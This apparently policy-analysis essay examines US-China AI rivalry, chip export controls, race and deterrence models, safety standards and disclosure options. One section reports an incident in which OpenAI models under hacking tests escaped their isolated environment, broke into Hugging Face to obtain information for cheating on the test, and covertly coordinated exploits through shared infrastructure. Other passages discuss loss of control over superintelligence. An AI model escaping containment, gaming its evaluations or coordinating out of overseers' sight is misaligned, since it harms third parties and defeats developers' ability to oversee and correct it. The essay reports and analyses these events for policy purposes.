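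Z.AI has adapted to the chip controls. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models three or four times as large. Scarcity may push Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently, which would make the controls less effective over time.

Beijing's public reaction to the rule was hostile. A foreign ministry spokesman called it economic coercion (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). These statements are weak evidence of what officials privately believe, since governments routinely protest against restrictions. In October the commerce ministry had objected in similar terms when Washington told its civilian agencies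 to stop using Chinese AI (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

Still, Chinese officials can read American policy correctly and feel threatened by it. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit China's ability to develop frontier AI for civilian as well as military purposes. The controls can therefore both slow China and confirm its fears. They widen the gap in capability and may raise enmity, and in the race models that combination gives the country that is behind more reason to take risks.

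So far China has responded mostly with trade measures. In June, after the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to a list of companies with military links, China retaliated by placing export controls on two American rare-earth companies. This did nothing to speed up Chinese AI. It would be more worrying if Beijing put its leading developers on a common project or gave one of them most of the country's best chips.

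### Britain, Europe and other states that rely on American models

America's allies depend on models that another government can cut off. Britain gets unusually good access through AISI, which tested Mythos Preview in April. The testing showed British officials what the model could do, but it did not let the country's hospitals or banks use the model to repair their networks. On 2 June Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos, partly to win back European organisations. The American export directive followed ten days later and made no exception for allies.

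AISI was still testing the best American models months later. By December it had run OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards switched off, which requires close cooperation from the company. But this access depends on the goodwill of the companies and the US government.

RUSI reports that, around the time of the cut-off, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans to design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". These are defence contractors, so the plan has an obvious security purpose, but it would count as in-house development only if the government owned or directed the work. Thales UK belongs to a French group, and any large training run would probably need American-designed chips, so "fully sovereign" overstates the model's likely independence.

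The European Commission announced its Technological Sovereignty Package in the same period. It includes support for European open-source AI tools and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would expand the computing infrastructure that frontier models need. The June cut-off gave the act's supporters a vivid example, but it cannot have prompted the act, which the Commission had been preparing since 2025.

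In June both plans were still at an early stage. The British companies had promised to design a model together, and the European act still needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments. In 2025 Britain set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit and the EU announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres, while private companies spent over $400 billion on AI infrastructure. The most concrete British product since June is AISI's Zero Energy range, which helps the country evaluate other people's models but does not give it one of its own. A contract for tens of thousands of chips, or a model that outsiders could test, would be better evidence of progress towards independence.

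Other countries are adapting open models or training regional ones. In February, Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. These governments are trying to avoid being cut off from AI models, much as the Pentagon wanted several suppliers. Few are trying to get ahead of other countries, but American restrictions may leave more of them dependent on China.

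### Testing the record for a race

If the United States and China are in a technology race, each should be reacting to the other, moving faster as a result, and skipping precautions it would otherwise have taken.

| Sign of a race | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to the other | Yes: chip controls, and Trump's concern for the American lead | Yes: cyber agents after Mythos, and draft penalties |
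| Speeds up because of the other | Yes, in military adoption, though it had other motives too | In cyber security; not shown for frontier models |
| Gives up safety because of the other | Partly: a shorter early-access period, and Hegseth's acceptance of "imperfect alignment" | Not shown |

The United States and China are clearly reacting to each other. In August, for example, Trump explained his hesitation about tighter AI controls by saying that he did not want to "come in second to China", according to The Next Web. The evidence that this rivalry has sped up AI development is strong only for the United States. China's AI Plus policy came before Mythos, and Chinese companies would compete for customers even without a foreign threat.

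The evidence on Chinese AI safety mostly points away from a race. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) describes an official 2024 framework on the danger of losing control of AI, which the authorities expanded in 2025. They have since begun to write rules to ensure that users keep the final say over what AI agents do. Chen Yixin, who heads China's main civilian intelligence agency as minister of state security, has called for stronger AI security. However, rules do not show how carefully companies test their models, and states can break their commitments, as the Soviet Union did when it expanded its germ weapons programme after signing a ban. Anthropic also warns that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards, so a chip shortage that encouraged distillation could make Chinese models less safe even if no official decided to accept more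 risk.

This evidence shows that the two governments are reacting to each other, but it does not establish that they are in a full race. The United States shows more signs of racing than China does. A country can race against a rival that is barely competing, as the United States did during the missile gap.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that talk of a race to superintelligence went far beyond the evidence that China was in one. He warned that such talk could bring about a real race. The Cairo Review describes a similar danger when American executives compare AI to nuclear weapons, because Beijing may read the comparison as a sign of Washington's intentions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also rejects the nuclear comparison, though his company has a commercial interest in selling chips to China.

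In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay warning that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and calling for continued limits on chip sales (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering. The day after the essay appeared, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race" and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI (translated in Zhang, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026). But Liu's reason for continuing was that other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He was describing commercial competition, and he did not mention any order from his government.

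Those who take the race seriously reply that Beijing's intentions matter less than what its companies can do. Chinese models are only months behind, and the PLA can use them whether or not their makers intended a military contest. This is a good reason to watch Chinese capabilities and defend networks against them, but a weaker reason to cut American safety work, because a company that sells cheap models to factories is not about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism has also weakened since he made it, because the reactions to Mythos and the chip rule have given each government more actual conduct to cite.

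### What a secret programme could hide

All of this evidence about China comes from its institutions' publications, its officials' public statements and unnamed sources who spoke to reporters. Military researchers have good reason to leave their best work out of journals, so Reuters' reviews probably cover the PLA's less sensitive work. Biopreparat shows that a state can keep a very large programme officially secret for years.

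The lack of any public trace is still evidence against a secret programme, and the harder such a programme would be to hide, the stronger that evidence is. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 20 percent chance that China has a secret state project to build frontier AI. If such a project would have a 30 percent chance of leaving a public trace by now, finding none should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 15 percent. If the chance of a trace were 80 percent, the estimate should fall to about 5 percent.

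A frontier AI project needs a large data centre and a lot of electricity, so satellites can detect it more easily than they could identify a Soviet biological weapons plant. But satellite images cannot show what the chips are computing, and a state could run a secret project inside a company's ordinary data centre. Chinese analysts face the same difficulty with secret American work. According to The Cairo Review, some have concluded from the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic that Washington will not let a company's values limit what the state does with AI.

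## Arguments for seeking a lead and for holding back

The United States and China must each decide how hard to push in AI without knowing what the other is doing in secret. The case for pushing hard became prominent in the United States in 2024. Aschenbrenner published his essays in June, and in October Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.).

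The case for seeking a lead depends on four claims: that rivals will not stop, that the United States can win a lead and keep it, that the lead will give time for safety work, and that Americans will use it well. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that racing must still be the best policy after rivals have reacted to it, a condition advocates often leave unstated. A country can finish a race stronger than its rival and still be worse off than if neither had raced.

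### Whether rivals would stop

Advocates usually say that China will race whatever the United States does. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) write that the race to superintelligence "is already on". They cite Chinese plans for infrastructure worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for local prices, which they think could be the first move in a national strategy. But China would also need data centres to put ordinary AI into its factories. The commission offered even less support for its recommendation. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission cited no evidence in its report that the Chinese government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

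Advocates can reply that they do not need to prove what Beijing intends today. A rival that is not racing now could start later, and Harris and Harris note that secure data centres take years to build. If the United States waited for proof, it might not have time to prepare. This is a good argument for an early start on preparations that take a long time, especially protection against spies, but a much weaker one for announcing a race, which could bring about the real contest that Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of.

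### Whether a lead would last

Nobody knows whether a lead could become decisive, and today's gaps are a matter of months. Even a modest lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists and concluded that until American developers improve their security, "there is no lead for us to lose". National security professionals described to them how an American company might lose at the last moment:

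1. The company comes close to superintelligence.
2. Chinese intelligence notices and steals what it needs to reproduce the work.
3. Chinese agents quietly sabotage the company's remaining work.
4. Chinese companies finish the stolen system themselves.

Harris and Harris want a national project at new, secure sites, with an intelligence operation that also disrupts rivals' projects. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and their published report has redactions, so outsiders cannot check the claim that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. The general worry about espionage is reasonable, given how many ways of stealing model weights RAND has identified.

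Security measures could reduce such a project's lead. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of researchers at the leading American developers are Chinese nationals, whom they regard as a security risk. Excluding them would remove many of the people who created the lead. Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that intense surveillance could discourage talented researchers from joining, and that concentrating the work at a few sites would make it easier for an enemy to attack.

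A lasting lead could also fall short of what its advocates want. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to get the political results it wanted. A partial lead over China might improve Washington's bargaining position without letting it dictate terms. If neither side gained even a partial lead, they could end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with proxy wars and more dangerous weapons.

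### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A leader could stop improving its systems for some months and work on alignment while its rival caught up, without first having to trust the rival or negotiate with it. In the two-state race model, a state that was far enough ahead chose complete safety, which gives this idea some support.

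In practice, the leader would have to know roughly how far ahead it was. A government that believed it was six months ahead and paused for three months would fall behind if its real lead was two months. The leader would also have to want to pause. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has made dominance its goal and, in their view, shown little concern for alignment. Trump's June memorandum does ask for reliable and controllable systems, but Hegseth's order put speed ahead of alignment.

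Racing also leaves safety researchers less time. Suppose superintelligence would take six years at an ordinary pace and three years in a race, and the winner has a one-year lead and spends all of it on safety. Researchers then get four years instead of six. An advocate of racing could answer that the last year is worth more than the early ones, because researchers could study systems close to superintelligence and use AI to help them. That may be true, but the benefit depends on the leader using the year for safety.

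### Who would control the winning system

Many advocates want a lead in order to protect liberal democracy from a Chinese government armed with superintelligence. Amodei hoped that democracies could turn their advantage into an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position at the end of the Cold War. Katzke and Futerman also prefer a democratic leader but doubt that the United States would remain a democracy. A company, official or agency that controlled a system capable of defeating every foreign army would have the same advantage over other Americans. Soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, but an AI system might not refuse unless its designers had prepared it to.

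Harris and Harris also take this danger seriously. They want controls modelled on the nuclear chain of command so that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. Eventually, they also want a way for the public to share its benefits. The comparison is awkward because an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. Nuclear procedures also govern a rare and specific decision, while officials might use a superintelligent system constantly.

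Other countries would also need reassurance. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that the United States could train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. An advocate of seeking a lead may still prefer an imperfect American monopoly to a Chinese one, but that preference is decisive only if one of the two countries must end up with a monopoly.

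### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that rival states do not have to race to build superintelligence. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this and act mainly to survive. These assumptions make racing attractive, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

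If superintelligence could neutralize a country's nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this danger only if the rival did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could still win. If the rival did not understand the stakes, there would be no race to win. Secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs huge data centres. The rival would think it could still win only if the race were very close, and then the leader would not have the comfortable margin that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety work.

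The United States gains little by racing to build advanced AI if China can steal the work. Better security could prevent the theft, but China would then be more tempted to attack.

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing makes people more likely to lose control of superintelligence, though they take no position on how likely that is overall. A lead would probably become decisive only if AI improved too quickly for rivals to catch up or intervene, and that speed would also leave engineers very little time to work out how to control each new system. The system would by assumption be strong enough to defeat the world's armies, so losing control of it would threaten the country that built it as well as its enemies.

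**Concentrated power.** A race would require speed and secrecy, leaving the public and its representatives little chance to decide who should control the result.

The prediction of war is probably the weakest part of the argument. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. They add that this could change if AI visibly began to improve itself rapidly, since the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

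An advocate of seeking a lead can also avoid the trap by assuming that AI will bring a large lead but not a decisive one. A rival would then have less reason to attack, and progress might be slow enough to control, but the United States would also have less reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the ordinary pursuit of better technology, which they do not rule out. Their argument therefore barely applies to an agency such as the NSA using Mythos to find flaws in foreign networks, which carries smaller risks and offers a smaller advantage.

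### When holding back pays

Some advocates accept these dangers but still think a race is unavoidable, because they see it as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is the better choice for each state whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman see it instead as a trust dilemma, in which each state races only because it fears that its rival will.

The table illustrates the difference with one state's payoffs, using higher numbers for outcomes it likes better. The other state has the same preferences.

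| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because the winner could still suffer a war, lose control of its system or fall under the rule of whoever runs it. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, racing alone is worth 3, racing when the rival also races is worth 2, and holding back alone is worth 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good as racing when p is at least two-thirds. A state that is 80 percent confident that its rival will hold back should hold back too, since it can expect 3.2 instead of 2.8. At 50 percent it should race, since it can expect 2.5 instead of 2.

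As mutual racing becomes more dangerous, a state needs less confidence that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. If the risk of war reduced the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, a state would need to be only 50 percent confident. Katzke and Futerman's example has a much wider gap, with 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing. Their printed table seems to have the payoffs for unequal choices reversed, giving 2 to the state that holds back alone and 0 to the one that races alone. If those two numbers are swapped to match their explanation, restraint is the better choice for a state that is more than about 11 percent confident.

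The conclusion fails if racing alone becomes more attractive than mutual restraint. If a government thinks it can control superintelligence and values racing alone at 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p however much the government trusts its rival. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance cannot solve it, because even a government that was certain its rival had stopped would race. Inspections would help only if the penalty for getting caught pushed the value of racing alone below 4.

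The game the two countries are playing therefore depends on how dangerous their leaders think winning would be, and the real danger matters only so far as they recognise it. Leaders in the two countries may also disagree about the danger. If Washington values racing alone at 5 and Beijing values it at 3, Washington will race, and Beijing will race because it expects Washington to.

Katzke and Futerman give another example of how much beliefs matter. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will choose to build. It would change its mind if it were convinced that the chance of China building one was below 10 percent. Inflated claims about China's plans can therefore do harm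 even if everyone who hears them is cautious and rational.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues expect threatened states to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, and propose using the threat of sabotage to change the payoffs. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. The threats would escalate, with physical strikes on data centres as a last resort. If sabotage ruined half of all attempts to race alone, leaving the racing state with nothing in those cases, the payoff of 5 in the example above would fall to an average of 2.5, and mutual restraint would again be the better outcome.

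Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain how MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it has to know who attacked. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival succeeds, and the risk of sabotage can deter the rival even if nobody can trace the saboteur. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that frontier AI projects make good targets because large data centres give off too much heat to be hidden easily underground, the chip supply chain is fragile and many developers have poor security.

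In a race, each state speeds up to stay ahead of the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that mutual deterrence would make both slow down. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence would also lead to agreements, since a state vulnerable to sabotage has a reason to let inspectors confirm that its work is harmless.

### Detecting a bid for dominance

A state can sabotage an AI project in time only if it knows what the project is doing. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, David Abecassis doubts that a state would know enough. The essay points out that developers themselves struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and that a model can gain abilities after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge those abilities through spies.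 The final stage, in which AI improves itself without human help, might also move too quickly for anyone to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this stage lasts months or years in most projections, and that inspections could provide earlier warning. Abecassis argues that relying on inspections is circular, because a state would need a credible threat to win inspections and would need inspections to make its threat credible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with ordinary spying and add inspections later. Spying seems workable for tracking the size of a data centre, but spies would find it harder to learn what the chips were computing, which is what a state would most need to know before it attacked.

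### Where the threshold lies

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is a clear trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the equivalent trigger for AI, but companies are moving towards that gradually. In February 2025, insiders told Harris and Harris that AI had already written as much as half of the code at their companies, and they expected the share to reach 75 percent by the end of the year. If a company automates a little more of its research each month, its rivals may never be able to identify a day when it passed the threshold.

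Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague thresholds can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is limited because a government knows when it is attacking a power grid, but it might not know that one of its companies had moved from AI-assisted research to the kind its rival considers intolerable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect regular talks to narrow the uncertainty, and small acts of sabotage to serve as warnings if talks fail.

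### Delay and escalation

Sabotage may also do too little damage. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If someone corrupts a training run, its developers can go back to an earlier saved copy. In the simulation exercises he knew of, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and both kept making progress.

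Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, make a related criticism. They argue that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers a successful attack, so if sabotage is the only penalty, the state might as well keep going and hope to escape. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still steer a determined state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. This is a sensible defence of a smaller claim, that MAIM might slow a race or make it less reckless without preventing it.

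To prevent a race, a state might have to threaten its rival with something worse than losing its AI project, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. That would bring two nuclear powers closer to war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They are right that a frightened state would have a motive to attack even without the doctrine. But they also expect governments to accept sabotage more readily as they grasp the stakes. If that happened, a false alarm would be more likely to end in an attack.

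Deterrence also conflicts with protecting a lead. Harris and Harris want to make American projects as hard as possible to penetrate, while MAIM requires them to remain vulnerable to sabotage. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity and build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Weak security would let in thieves as well as saboteurs, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if strong security stopped cyberattacks and covert sabotage from working, only missile strikes would be left.

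*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that the balance also requires each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leader's models.

Delaney puts rough numbers on the argument, based on his own judgement and assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6).

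Delaney thinks that whether anyone should want MAIM to succeed depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without a long delay, and how one feels about sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless without a pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who thinks it is fairly easy would see little reason to.

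### Making second place less frightening

Other analysts want to reduce the fear of losing, so that states feel less need to race or attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If a country could withstand whatever a rival's AGI did to it, the rival would gain less by attacking, and states would be less inclined to believe that the first to reach AGI wins everything.

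In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that even a purely competitive government should care about resilience. He measures success by the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, and concludes that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it handles failures better. A country can also repair its networks and prepare for accidents without anyone else's agreement. The approach is much less convincing if the winner could disarm everybody else, because resilience takes time to build and nobody would know what to prepare for.

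Sarah Kreps shares this concern for stability but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, she argues that developing AGI faster could bring clarity and so make the rivalry more stable. Clarity would help if leaders currently exaggerate what AGI can do, but it would be destabilizing if they learned that a decisive lead was possible and that a rival was close to it. In the race models, too, two states that discover they are level may take more risks.

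### How talk of a race lowers safety standards

Belief in an AI race can do damage well before anyone builds superintelligence. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that claims about an arms race with China are eroding the safety standards armed forces already have. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

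They contrast today's debate with the views of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr developed his methods during a nuclear arms race, yet he did not treat the race as a reason to accept more danger. He wanted engineers to measure risks and society to decide how much was acceptable. For nuclear power, he proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life.

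Engineers still use numerical limits of this kind. One common scale, the safety integrity level, limits how often a safety function may fail when needed. At level 1, the lowest level, the function may fail 1 to 10 percent of the time, compared with 0.001 to 0.01 percent at level 4.

Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies use this field's terms without its rigour. A traditional safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. AI companies apply the term to claims like "a model will not cause a 'large-scale catastrophe'", without defining a catastrophe or giving an acceptable probability of one. They also test models on general tasks. Khlaaf and Myers West observe that aviation regulators would not approve a "generic" vehicle, and a model's score on puzzles is a poor guide to how often it will misidentify a target.

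Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate models for defence. They say the task force tested general capabilities instead of building on established safety methods, and that the Pentagon then replaced it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

The paper's argument is stronger as a criticism of the tests than as proof that a race caused them. The Osprey programme skipped tests because of a funding deadline, and the Pentagon might have adopted general tests simply because companies already had them. Hegseth's January 2026 orders came after the paper but support its argument better than Task Force Lima does, because he justified accepting more risk by the need for speed.

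Khlaaf and Myers West are less persuasive when they dismiss dangerous capabilities as speculative. AISI has since observed models taking over entire simulated networks. These tests measure what an attacker could do with a model, which a safety integrity level does not. An armed force needs both kinds of evidence.

They also argue that lower standards could deprive the United States of the advantage it is trying to gain. Military versions of commercial models are not fully separate from the public ones, so an enemy can search the public version for weaknesses that the military version shares.

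## Disclosure and agreements as ways to limit a race

A developer or evaluator that discovers a dangerous capability has to decide whom to tell and how much to reveal. It can publish a report, brief one government privately, inform only those who must fix a weakness, or inform rival governments simultaneously. The choice partly determines who gets a head start and how much others have to guess.

OpenAI faced this choice in July 2026. While it was testing models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts.

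OpenAI could have revealed the flaw, the steps of the attack, the models' general ability, or the mistakes that let them escape. Few people needed to know all of this.

### The Hugging Face incident by four routes

**A public report**, which OpenAI chose, lets everyone, including criminals, Chinese intelligence officers and American agencies looking for better hacking tools, learn that models can carry out such an attack without instructions. Readers learn that something is possible, as OpenAI's competitors did from o1, but a careful report does not explain how to do it. CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods and limitations for an audit, without publishing instructions that would help an attacker.

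Public reports also allow the most oversight. According to a later timeline of the incident cited by CSIS, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before the break-in. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their means of communication. Lawmakers and customers could hardly have asked about those warning signs if they had never heard of the attack.

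**A private briefing** to the US government would have let officials protect federal networks and ask OpenAI to restrict the models, as they had just done with GPT-5.6. Officials could also have kept the flaw secret and used it against foreign networks until somebody else found it. Hugging Face would have depended on them for the information it needed. Only officials with the right clearances, and perhaps a few members of Congress, could have asked whether OpenAI had ignored warnings.

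A briefing is quick and can include details too dangerous to publish, but it may give one state a unilateral advantage. A company that also wanted to let an ally examine the models might not know whether the secret American framework allowed it, a question Conner leaves open.

Defensive disclosure would have gone only to Hugging Face and the maker of the flawed software. The maker could have written a fix, and Hugging Face could have searched its systems for damage. Hugging Face did use AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, so this route has well-tested rules.

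But neither company would have had the authority to examine how OpenAI trains its models, and the public would have learned nothing about the models' abilities. A clearinghouse such as GOLD EAGLE, a new American scheme that CSIS praises, could pass warnings about flaws to many more defenders. If intelligence agencies take part in such a scheme, it needs a rule against using the flaws in attacks in the meantime. Organisations that are left out may still feel threatened, as Chinese analysts did when Project Glasswing did not include their country's banks.

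**Simultaneous disclosure** would have meant telling the American and Chinese governments about the intrusion at the same time, so that neither had a head start. Chinese companies publish models on Hugging Face, so Chinese officials who noticed the intrusion might have suspected American spies. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that states could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. A short notice could have listed the systems that the models entered and stated that no government had ordered the attack.

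Beijing would have had good reason to doubt the notice, because a state could describe real espionage as an accident. Hugging Face's logs would have helped verify it, since OpenAI did not control them. Each government could have questioned the other's account, but the public would have known nothing unless one of them published it. An American company would also risk breaking export rules if it sent Beijing technical details, so governments are better placed to send such notices.

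A developer can use several of these routes in turn. After an incident like this one, it could tell Hugging Face and the software maker at once, have its government notify others whose systems were at risk, and publish a report when the fix was ready. The report should include the earlier warnings and leave out the exploit. The period before publication needs a deadline, because officials who find a secret useful can usually find a reason to keep it longer.

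### Whether silence is safer

Critics of disclosure can argue that every route spreads an idea that nobody can take back. Zawahiri's message about germ weapons is evidence for this attention hazard. If a developer found that its model could help design a kind of weapon that nobody else was considering, it might well be right to tell only a very small group. The argument is weaker for hacking, because intelligence agencies are already looking for such abilities and competing models often reach them within months.

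States may learn the secret anyway, from spies, leaks or employees who change jobs. Even silence can reveal it, as it did to Flerov in 1942. Officials who have only fragments may then overestimate a rival, as American officials did when they feared a missile gap. In the Hugging Face case, a second company with evidence of a break-in would also have had to keep quiet. A Chinese official who heard only a rumour that OpenAI's models had attacked another company's network could reasonably have taken the attack for a weapons test.

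Disclosure can also make a race worse, even when it is accurate. In the race models, competitors who learn that they are evenly matched take more risks if the race is decisive enough. A government should therefore be more willing to tell a rival what it is doing about a danger than exactly how strong its best model is.

Developers can also reduce exaggeration by reporting what a test leaves out. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10 percent of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 34 percent of the group with the model would have. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the practical work. A foreign ministry that saw only the first result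 might greatly overestimate what the models could do for a weapons programme.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. In November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the affirmation in their written accounts of the meeting, but it was not a treaty and had no means of verification. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed.

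Mythos helped revive the talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to China in May, because the model had alarmed both governments. This complicates the prediction about security agencies, since news of the same capability led the NSA to adopt a hacking tool and American diplomats to approach China. The diplomats' motives were partly competitive, as Washington was also worried about a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos and wanted to raise the alleged copying of American models, according to ThePrint.

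In September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the U.S. and Chinese governments each announced in writing a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two parallel announcements, which are nearly identical. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

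Neither text defines "incident". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says the two sides had not settled who would judge whether a threat was serious enough to report. A loose definition could let a government stay silent about anything embarrassing, while a strict one might require it to reveal a secret model's abilities.

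The commentary suggests that the channel grew out of the near-raid on a Chinese cargo ship, which CNN revealed two days before negotiators met in New York. The timing is consistent with this, but officials had been discussing a channel since May, so CNN's report could at most have added urgency.

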